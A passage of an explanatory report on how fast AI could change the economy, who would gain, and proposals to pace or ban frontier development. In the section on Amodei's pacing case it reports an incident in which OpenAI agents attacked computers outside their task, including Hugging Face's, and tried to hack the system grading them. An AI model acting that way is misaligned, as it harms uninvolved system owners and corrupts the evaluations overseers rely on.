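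A two-sector example with invented numbers shows how this slows growth. Each sector starts with half of all spending, and people always want the two products in the same proportion. Productivity rises by 30% a year in the automated sector and by 1% in the other.

| | First year | Eleventh year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow sector's share of spending at the start of the year | 50% | 93% |
| Growth of the whole economy | 13.7% | 2.7% |

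The automated sector is still improving as fast as ever in the eleventh year, but it now makes up so little of spending that the improvement hardly matters. Software is only about 2% of American GDP, so even an unlimited free supply of it would make an economy of this kind only about 2% richer.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only when machines can perform the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that limit output. He adds that risks may arrive sooner than benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman only at software would add little to GDP but could badly damage the financial system.

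The faster automation proceeds, the sooner growth accelerates. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports a result from Jones and Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow and forecasts at least 30% a year by then, because it predicts earlier automation.

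The two camps agree on more of the economics than a reader might guess from these numbers. Korinek and Suh's model also treats tasks as poor substitutes for one another, and growth still reaches 18% once no tasks are left for humans. The main disagreement is over whether AI and robots will soon be able to do care work, construction and the other slow jobs, and whether people will let them. The history of automation cannot settle this, because no earlier machine could have taken over nearly all the weak links.

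### Genius on demand

Growth models treat labour as a single supply, so they cannot show what happens inside a law firm or a hospital when expert ability becomes plentiful. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) start from Amodei's "country of geniuses" and ask who would do which work.

In the model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and only the answer to the one in the middle is known. Questions close to the middle are similar to that one. Routine workers apply what is known, as a junior doctor does with a standard diagnosis. Their answers become less reliable with distance from the known point, and beyond a distance q it is better for them not to answer. Geniuses work out a correct answer to any question, as a specialist might for a patient with strange symptoms. This takes effort, which rises with the square of the distance.

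If d is the distance from the known point, the value of an answer is:

- from a routine worker, 1 − d/q, or zero when d is greater than q
- from a genius, 1 − ηd², where η is a cost parameter

The table shows a case with q = 0.25 and η = 2. The last column adds an AI genius that is less efficient than a human one, with a cost parameter of 3.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | Human genius's advantage over routine worker | AI genius |
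|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 0.25, where routine workers give up | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.81 |
| 0.5, the far edge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A manager with only a few human geniuses should assign them questions at a distance of about 0.25, where routine workers become useless but a genius's costs are still moderate. The strangest questions go unanswered because a genius's time is worth more on other questions.

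Then a practically unlimited supply of AI geniuses arrives. In the short run, the organisation gives routine workers the same work as before, perhaps because of contracts or habit. The AI takes over the easier part of the human geniuses' work and answers questions that nobody had time for. The human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the table, that advantage rises from about 0.06 at a distance of 0.25 to 0.25 at the far edge.

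In the long run, the manager reassigns work so that each question goes to whoever answers it best. Routine workers lose all their work if the AI's cost parameter is no higher than 1/q², which is 16 in this case. The AI could therefore be eight times as costly as a human genius at the same question and still replace every routine worker. Most routine workers would keep their jobs until the organisation changed how it assigns work, so job losses in the first year or two after the AI arrived would understate the long-run effect.

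The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The AI always gets the right answer, the manager can see how hard each question is, and computing power carries no charge beyond the cost parameter. The model contains no wages and no new jobs for displaced workers. The geniuses' answers are used once and then forgotten, so the model leaves out the accumulation of knowledge that drives growth in the explosive-growth models. Agrawal and colleagues think the most valuable uses of AI may come from combining it with people instead of replacing them.

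### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents made forecasts for the American economy, first overall and then assuming that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid.

In the rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Automated researchers finish in months or days what now takes years, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario describes what AI can do at a cost and reliability similar to a person's, but does not specify how widely people use it. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

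| Median forecast | GDP growth, 2045–49, overall view | GDP growth, 2045–49, rapid AI progress | Adults working or seeking work in 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Even if machines can do most human tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth in 2050 to be only one percentage point higher than otherwise. That would still make the economy 25% larger by then. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% now to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Most of the rest comes from an ageing population.

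The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and falling immigration. These are reasonable grounds for a low forecast for 2030 but less convincing for 2050, when companies would have had two decades to adopt the technology and could have used it to build power stations and chip factories.

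There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for 2045–49 under rapid progress, which gave a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%. Some respondents also expected employment to fall much more than the median forecast. Most of the disagreement was about how very capable AI would affect the economy rather than how soon it would arrive, so new evidence of AI's abilities may do little to reduce it.

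The survey has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed it, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, although the survey results are adjusted for experience and region. The survey also closed before AI's most striking mathematical results of 2026. Knowing about them might have raised the 14% figure, but they are less relevant to the forecasts that already assumed rapid progress.

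### What payroll records show so far

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its data to follow the same set of American firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, and compares employment by age in each group.

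They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs therefore fell by 19% relative to the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline. This helps explain why employment rates for young adults can look normal in national statistics.

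The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young people in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's model Claude to do a task for them. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. Base pay has barely changed, although the data exclude bonuses and shares. *Genius on Demand* gives reason to expect something similar, because junior staff do much of the work that applies existing knowledge. But in the paper's model, displacement comes after work is reorganised, and payroll records do not show whether that has happened.

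Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. But accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate from about 18% to 9%. Education might be the real explanation, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted students' learning. Or AI might affect graduate occupations more, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

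Young people's employment in the exposed occupations also had an unusual boom during the pandemic. Compared with employment in the least exposed jobs, it rose by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reverse the boom, and the other 17 take relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level.

National data show a much smaller effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 2% in a large government survey and 13% in the ADP records, which come mostly from larger firms. A Danish study that Karger and colleagues cite found a similar decline in early-career jobs, but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted AI. The American pattern is a good reason to watch entry-level hiring closely, but it does not yet show how many jobs AI has removed.

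Widespread use of AI also doesn't mean that companies are earning much from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers used AI, but Acemoglu doubts that most companies have become much more productive.

### Observations that would tell the models apart

Today's unremarkable economic statistics are consistent with nearly all of these models. In weak-link models, growth accelerates late, and in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise before they collapse. A few more years of ordinary growth and rising pay would be evidence against the fastest forecasts, but would not show that machines will never replace most labour.

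GDP is also a poor early signal, because building datacentres adds to it whether or not anybody uses them well. Total factor productivity is more informative. It has recently grown by about 1% a year, and Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.07 points would be too small to notice. If productivity growth rose to 2% for a few years and then fell back, companies would probably have finished adopting AI for existing tasks. If it stayed high or kept rising after adoption slowed, faster research would be a more likely cause.

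Economists could test the weak-link argument by tracking prices and spending. Suppose AI makes legal advice much cheaper. If people then spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on care and housing, the Baumol effect is at work. If they buy so much more advice that its share of spending rises, cheap tasks can make up for scarce ones more easily than these models assume.

Pay in jobs that machines cannot yet do is another useful sign. In a weak-link economy, nurses and electricians should eventually earn more as everything else becomes cheap. If their pay falls for many years while output grows quickly, labour is probably ceasing to be scarce. A brief fall would be ambiguous, since displaced office workers might crowd into these jobs before investment caught up, as in the burst scenario.

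*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests measuring physical expansion as well, because GDP is hard to interpret when many products are new. If factories, power stations and robots multiplied much faster than the people who run them, without a fall in output per machine, that would strongly support the replacement models. The key measure for the research models is how much AI efficiency improves each time total research effort doubles.

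Testing *Genius on Demand* requires records from inside firms that show when a company changed which work it gives to junior staff, and whether it began answering questions it used to leave unanswered. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not would be easier, but the first firms to adopt it may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

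## Acting early, waiting for evidence, or slowing development

People who want governments to prepare for a rapid arrival often argue that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. If highly capable AI researchers arrive early and nobody is ready, the damage could be enormous, but if they arrive late, a government that prepared has only spent some money sooner than it had to. Sarma and colleagues call this the "asymmetry of costs" and present arguments for and against it.

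A country unprepared for transformative AI in the early 2030s might face dangerous systems without safeguards, confused regulation, and rivals with better plans pulling ahead. If transformative AI came only in 2050, a country that had prepared early would have paid for testing laboratories, technical staff and monitoring sooner than necessary, but it could use all of them anyway.

However, money and attention spent on a speculative danger cannot go to present problems. A badly designed rule can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source development, or stop people from using today's AI to defend themselves. Officials easily overlook these drawbacks because nobody can count inventions researchers never attempted. Sarma and colleagues add that the asymmetry can justify almost any amount of spending, since a little more money might always help prevent some catastrophe.

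### When preparation pays

Suppose, for illustration, that preparation costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 if AI researchers arrive early. The expected benefit is 20 times the probability of an early arrival, so preparing is worthwhile whenever that probability is above 5%. A government could therefore doubt most forecasts of an early arrival and still want to prepare.

That calculation assumes that preparation always works and never does harm. Suppose it works only half the time and does a further harm of 1 if AI researchers arrive late, perhaps by keeping useful products off the market. The expected benefit falls to 10p, and the expected cost rises to 1 + (1 − p). Preparing now is then worthwhile only if p is above 2/11, or about 18%. If the further harm were 5, the threshold would be 40%. The asymmetry is therefore a good argument for training evaluators, but a much weaker one for a rule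 that might hold back an industry for decades.

The possible loss has no obvious upper limit, which creates a danger of unlimited spending. Someone who puts the loss at 20,000 instead of 20 can justify preparing for a chance of one in 20,000. But the right amount to spend also depends on how much each additional unit would achieve. Suppose the chance of an early arrival is 25%, and each unit of spending halves the remaining loss. With a loss of 20, the first unit saves 2.5 on average, the second saves 1.25 and the third saves about 0.6, which is less than it costs, so the government should stop after two. If the loss were ten times as large, it should stop after five.

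Officials who cannot agree on any probability could use a rule called minimax regret, under which they pick the option whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best choice, is smallest. In the first case above, where preparation always works, it gives:

| | Cost if arrival is early | Cost if arrival is late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
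| Do not prepare | 20 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The rule favours preparing, but would do so even if the chance of an early arrival were one in a million, when preparing would be a waste. Because the rule ignores likelihood, anyone can change the result by adding an extreme future to the list. The rule is more useful for showing the risks of each choice than for deciding between them.

### The value of waiting to learn

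A government may do better to wait before preparing if it will soon know more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that highly capable AI researchers will arrive early, and evidence in a year will show whether they will. A government that prepares now spends 1 unit. A government that waits spends 1 unit only if the evidence points to an early arrival, so it spends 0.2 on average, and the value of waiting is the 0.8 it saves.

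This saving disappears if the evidence comes too late to act on. Let d be the chance that this happens if arrival is early. The average cost of waiting is 0.2 × (1 + 19d), which exceeds the cost of preparing now if d is above about 21%. If a testing laboratory takes three years to build and the evidence comes only one year before arrival, d is 100% and waiting costs 4 on average. Waiting also has no value if the evidence would not change the government's decision, or if nobody is collecting it.

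Governments can often take the slow steps now and leave the rest until there is more evidence. Suppose the slow steps, such as recruiting experts and passing a law that gives them access to companies' models, make up a quarter of the cost. Taking them now costs 0.25, and finishing the work if necessary adds 0.15 on average, for a total of 0.4. This is twice the cost of waiting when there is certain to be enough time, but a tenth of the cost when there is not. McAfee similarly proposes that governments build the ability to respond quickly.

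### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied the value of waiting to a technology spreading through a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology has a disastrous use. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using language models even after teachers found that the models harmed learning.

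A more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will happen.

In the simplest version, where both technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − h)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracketed term is the present value of the losses to a sector that could not switch back. It depends on the damage δ, measured as a multiple of the sector's output, the discount rate ρ, and the growth rates g and h of the old and new technologies.

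In their example, people initially believe there is a 20% chance of a disaster. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that have switched would be trapped, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The formula gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched if no disaster has happened:

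| Years since the start | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | less than 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as the fear of disaster fades. After 20 years without a disaster, the believed chance of one has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years it is about 3%. The better technology should eventually spread more slowly, because it would do more damage in a disaster and a short delay loses little when most of its benefits are far in the future.

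Private firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm, and its order of adoption across sectors may also be wrong. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even though this severely damages democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes tailored to each sector could correct this, but a government would need detailed knowledge of the harms to set them. A simpler measure is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and let firms in other sectors decide when to adopt it.

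The numbers depend on guesses, and some of the assumptions fit AI researchers badly. People in the model learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they can learn only from use, they learn nothing when every sector waits, and early trials in low-risk sectors become more valuable. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, so it cannot describe an economy growing by 18% a year. The model concerns adoption and assumes the technology keeps improving at the same rate, so it supports caution about putting AI into schools and banks more directly than it supports slowing research in AI laboratories.

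Acemoglu and Lensman do not model rival countries. If the harm stays inside the country that adopts the technology, an impatient rival makes waiting more attractive, because the cautious country can learn from the rival's mistakes. The opposite is true if the harm crosses borders, as an engineered disease would. Suppose each of two countries gains 1.5 by adopting quickly. Each country that does so adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both lose 20, so each quick adoption causes an average loss of 1 to each country.

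| | Country B waits | Country B adopts quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Country A waits | Both get 0 | A loses 1, B gains 0.5 |
| Country A adopts quickly | A gains 0.5, B loses 1 | Both lose 0.5 |

Each country is better off by 0.5 if it adopts quickly, whatever the other does, but both lose if both adopt quickly. A country that is cautious alone gives up this gain and removes only half of the danger. A military advantage for the faster country would make the problem worse. The case for slowing down then depends on whether the countries can reach an agreement and verify that both are keeping it.

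### Helping early-arrival worlds first

Some people who are very uncertain about timelines still put most of their effort into preparing for an early arrival. They reason that if AI researchers arrive in three years, only the people working on the problem now will have time to help. If the AI arrives in 25 years, they expect many more people to have worked on the problem by then, and therefore one person's contribution today to matter less.

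Suppose people will do 1,000 years of AI safety work before an early arrival and 20,000 before a late one, and that the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total. An extra year is then worth 20 times as much in the early case. If an extra year is worth 1 in the late case and the chance of an early arrival is only 10%, a year of work aimed at an early arrival has an expected value of 2, compared with 0.9 for a year aimed at a late one. The two are equal when the chance of an early arrival is slightly below 5%.

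Work to prepare for a late arrival can also be wasted if the technology changes. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of Plan A's creators, gives the hypothetical example of researchers who studied AI safety for years before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They would have had to discard most of their work.

There are good replies to this argument. If very little can be done in three years, an extra person may achieve nothing in the early case, even if few others are helping. Some work also grows in value over time. In the late case, a researcher who trains ten students will have added far more people to the effort than the calculation allows for. The argument applies better to an individual or a small charity than to a government, which cannot assume that others will do the work later. The number of experts available in 15 years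 depends partly on which universities and agencies the government funds now.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Governments and companies could try to gain more time to prepare through pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to understand dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models can do both, and researchers can learn a great deal from them. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, developers would also use the time to test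 models and study what happens inside them.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One was the speed-up in AI research since the summer of 2026, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

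In September he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he also wants to require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

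Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, with an exception for safety work. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

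*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

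In the same model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians with wide ranges, and they depend on the group's view of how AI speeds up research. They still show that a delay to one step can be much longer than the resulting delay to the final result.

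None of these measures would provide the year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day rule to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if six more generations of Claude were needed to reach a critical level, which he considers an optimistic assumption, 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks. Amodei describes the rule as a small first step. Lifland thinks it has some value as practice for a longer wait, but that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

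### Plan A

The AI Futures Project set out a much longer delay in July 2026. In its recommended scenario, Plan A, the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* reports that the two countries pause new models but keep using existing ones, and that most other countries join them by 2030. Until 2035 they gradually put AI to work while keeping it at or below the level of top human experts. They hold that limit for several more years, until researchers can reliably train honest AI and prove that they have succeeded.

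Kokotajlo and colleagues want companies to publish their AI research, so that every government can see what is happening and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Under the agreement they propose, the United States and China would also build their new datacentres within each other's reach, with American ones perhaps in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy its own datacentres before the other seized them, so neither would gain a head start in a new race.

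*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that how countries use a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. Researchers need access to models that resemble the dangerous ones, help from AI in studying them, and permission to choose safer designs that cost more to run. The post gives a well-run ten-year Plan A a 95% chance of a great future, compared with 50% for a crude ten-year limit on computing power and 20% for no slowdown. These are the author's personal judgements, and the 95% assumes that the plan follows its intended path. One of the co-authors estimates a 50% chance that the deal will break down or seriously degrade within ten years.

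A slowdown that comes too early or is badly run can make things worse. It can use up political support before the dangerous systems exist, or let rivals catch up. Companies may also accumulate chips during a pause, making progress faster and harder to control once the pause ends. People who are extremely worried about AI raise this objection to acting too early.

Delaying development for too long is also risky. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that arms control treaties often collapse and that a country could use hidden chips for a secret project. As chips and methods improve, dangerous training runs could also eventually fit on a university's computers. If the chance of collapse stayed the same each year, a deal with a 50% chance of lasting ten years would have a 12.5% chance of lasting 30. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* gives similar reasons for rejecting a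 complete and permanent pause.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, and introduced a bill in September 2026 to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that Sanders proposed a 20-year prison term for developing such AI, comparable to the punishment for illegally developing nuclear weapons. According to Common Dreams, Casar argues that slowing development is not enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control.

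A ban on building superintelligence makes sense for people who think nobody will learn to control it soon, or that a few companies should not decide whether to build it. Congress could repeal the ban if the evidence changed, so the burden of proof would be on those who wanted to build it. But lawmakers would have to define an ability that does not exist yet. Companies could work around a definition that is too narrow, and may have to withdraw useful systems under one that is too broad. An American ban would also leave developers in other countries free to continue.

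### Rivals and broken promises

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei proposes protecting the American lead over China by restricting chip exports and making models harder to steal or imitate. But that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is less than the extra year or two he hopes for. The United States could not gain that much time without Chinese cooperation unless export controls greatly widened its lead, and those controls make it easier for China to dismiss a slowdown as an attempt to hold it back.

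Plan A relies on China wanting a deal because it is behind in AI and an enforced tie would improve its position. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Kokotajlo and colleagues, doubts that Chinese leaders would see it this way. China leads in batteries, robots and electricity production, and its leaders may not believe that being about eight months behind in AI threatens their country's future. One of the plan's creators replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both governments have to want a deal at the same time.

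Another objection in the critique is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, Chinese regulators want to allow a new method that lets AI learn on the job, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until both countries agree to a ban. A government might reasonably want better rules before it puts its most valuable datacentres within a rival's reach. The plan's creators think even this arrangement would be better than an uncontrolled race, but they would still have to persuade both governments to sign it.

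Other countries and companies might also cheat. Within a company, Amodei's embedded evaluators would check whether staff followed the rules, as some bank supervisors do. They could see whether researchers used a new model before its waiting period ended, although they would have to judge whether a project counted as exempt safety work. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, because companies may keep much of the evidence secret, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

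Chips are the easiest thing to check in an agreement between countries. Only a few factories can make advanced ones, and most existing chips sit in enormous datacentres that are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that sales records and inspections could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Equipment to monitor what the datacentres are doing would take another year or two to develop. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* nevertheless puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal, or is about to, at around 20%. These estimates come from the people who designed the plan, and governments would want independent ones before relying on them.

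### Delayed cures

Slower progress could also lead to deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay leads to 10 million deaths that faster progress would have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the delay still saves lives on balance, in expectation, if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than about one-eighth of a percentage point. For a disaster that would kill 100 million people, the reduction has to be more than 10 percentage points. People who agree about the value of cures can therefore disagree about pacing because they fear different disasters, or because they doubt that another year would make any of them less likely.

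Slowing AI could delay new treatments by much less time than it delays AI itself. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models, which Semafor's *View* argues are already good enough to drive years of innovation. In the Plan A scenario, the economy is growing by about 100% a year in 2035, five years before superintelligence. A government that slowed AI could also make up some of the lost time by speeding up trials and approval. This argument is less convincing for diseases that only a much more capable AI could help cure.

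### Power in the hands of regulators

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks regulators are the weak point in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but says nothing about the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects regulatory capture.

Amodei wants a clear administrative process for any decision to block a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. The bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress goes further by allowing only the Commerce Department to act, and only if it persuades a federal judge that the model poses a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. This protects companies from a hostile official but makes it harder to stop a model when the evidence is incomplete, which is when early action matters most. Lifland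 expects decisions to be disputed under any procedure because the science of measuring these risks is so immature. He still prefers giving the government power to block models to letting companies judge the risks of their own products.

Plan A would give governments much more power. Nearly all AI would run in datacentres that governments could monitor, and the plan would ban more advanced open-weight models. According to the critique of the plan, if people use AI for business, engineering and politics, governments could watch almost everything they do. The plan allows some private use, but has no strong mechanism to stop a government from ending it. One of the plan's creators replied that surveillance would be worse in an uncontrolled race, where fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He also said that the plan would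 still work with open-weight models and much more private use. Both changes would reduce the power of governments, but make it harder to detect a dangerous project.

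## Who would receive the benefits

Economic growth would not by itself make most people richer, however fast AI advances. Most families live mainly on wages, and governments in rich countries rely heavily on taxing those wages. If AI systems did much of the work that people now do, the income from that work would go first to the owners of the models, chips and datacentres.

Suppose output doubles while the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, falls from 60% to 30%. The last row of the table uses invented tax rates of 30% on pay and 15% on income from capital.

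| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Paid for work | 60 | 60 |
| Paid to owners of capital | 40 | 140 |
| Tax revenue | 24 | 39 |

Total pay does not change, so the whole gain goes to the owners of capital. The government collects more money than before, but its revenue falls from 24% of output to 19.5%. If the labour share halved and output did not grow, the same fall would leave the government with less money than before, just when more people needed help. A finance ministry therefore has most to fear from AI that replaces workers without adding much to output.

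Most OECD countries tax labour considerably more heavily than capital, as Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, so productivity growth may bring in less revenue than governments expect. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, thinks this concern is overstated and advises governments not to change the tax base on the assumption that labour income will fall.

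The division between workers and owners is one of several that matter. AI could also enrich some companies at the expense of others, widen the gap between countries, and give some people new medicines and knowledge years before the rest. A measure that narrows one gap may not narrow another. For example, an American fund that shared AI profits among all Americans would leave Kenyans no better off.

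### Inequality once capital replaces labour

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that AI will remove the main limit on the share of income that goes to owners of capital. As long as machines need workers, each added machine earns less than the last, while wages rise. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. If machines no longer needed workers, returns would stop falling in this way, and nearly all income would eventually go to owners.

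Ownership is much less equal than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Among the poorer 50%, about half of wealth is property, mostly homes, which are unlikely to gain much value from automation. Some of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers cannot easily invest in them.

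The gap would then widen if the rich saved a larger share of their income and earned higher returns, as they do now. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 20% a year and reinvests 90% of its earnings. Another has $100,000, earns 15% and reinvests 50%. The first family starts out 100 times as rich as the second and is about 645 times as rich after 20 years. The second family's wealth also more than quadruples in that time, so extreme inequality doesn't necessarily mean widespread poverty. But a family with no capital and no wages would have nothing to reinvest.

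Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global because investors could easily move their capital. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all the earnings from both into the other. At a return of 5% a year, the second country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. At 100%, this would take less than a year. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, because they would not need a skilled local workforce.

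In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes that the labour share will fall to zero and that a global capital tax would then be the only answer. He points out that the argument mixes separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually bears a tax. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects people to create new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them. He also thinks it is contradictory to imagine AI doing everything while property law stays the same.

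Thompson's second objection is more damaging because the forecast depends on courts and police protecting a tiny group's property for generations. But the objection is not reassuring, since if property laws broke down, AI systems or whoever controlled them might take the property instead of sharing it. The farming example is weaker evidence because displaced farm workers moved into jobs that no machine could do.

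### What to tax as labour income shrinks

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, would start with taxes on consumption. In their model, as the labour share approaches zero, so does the maximum share of output that a government can raise by taxing wages. But a government can tax what people buy as long as they still consume most of what the economy produces.

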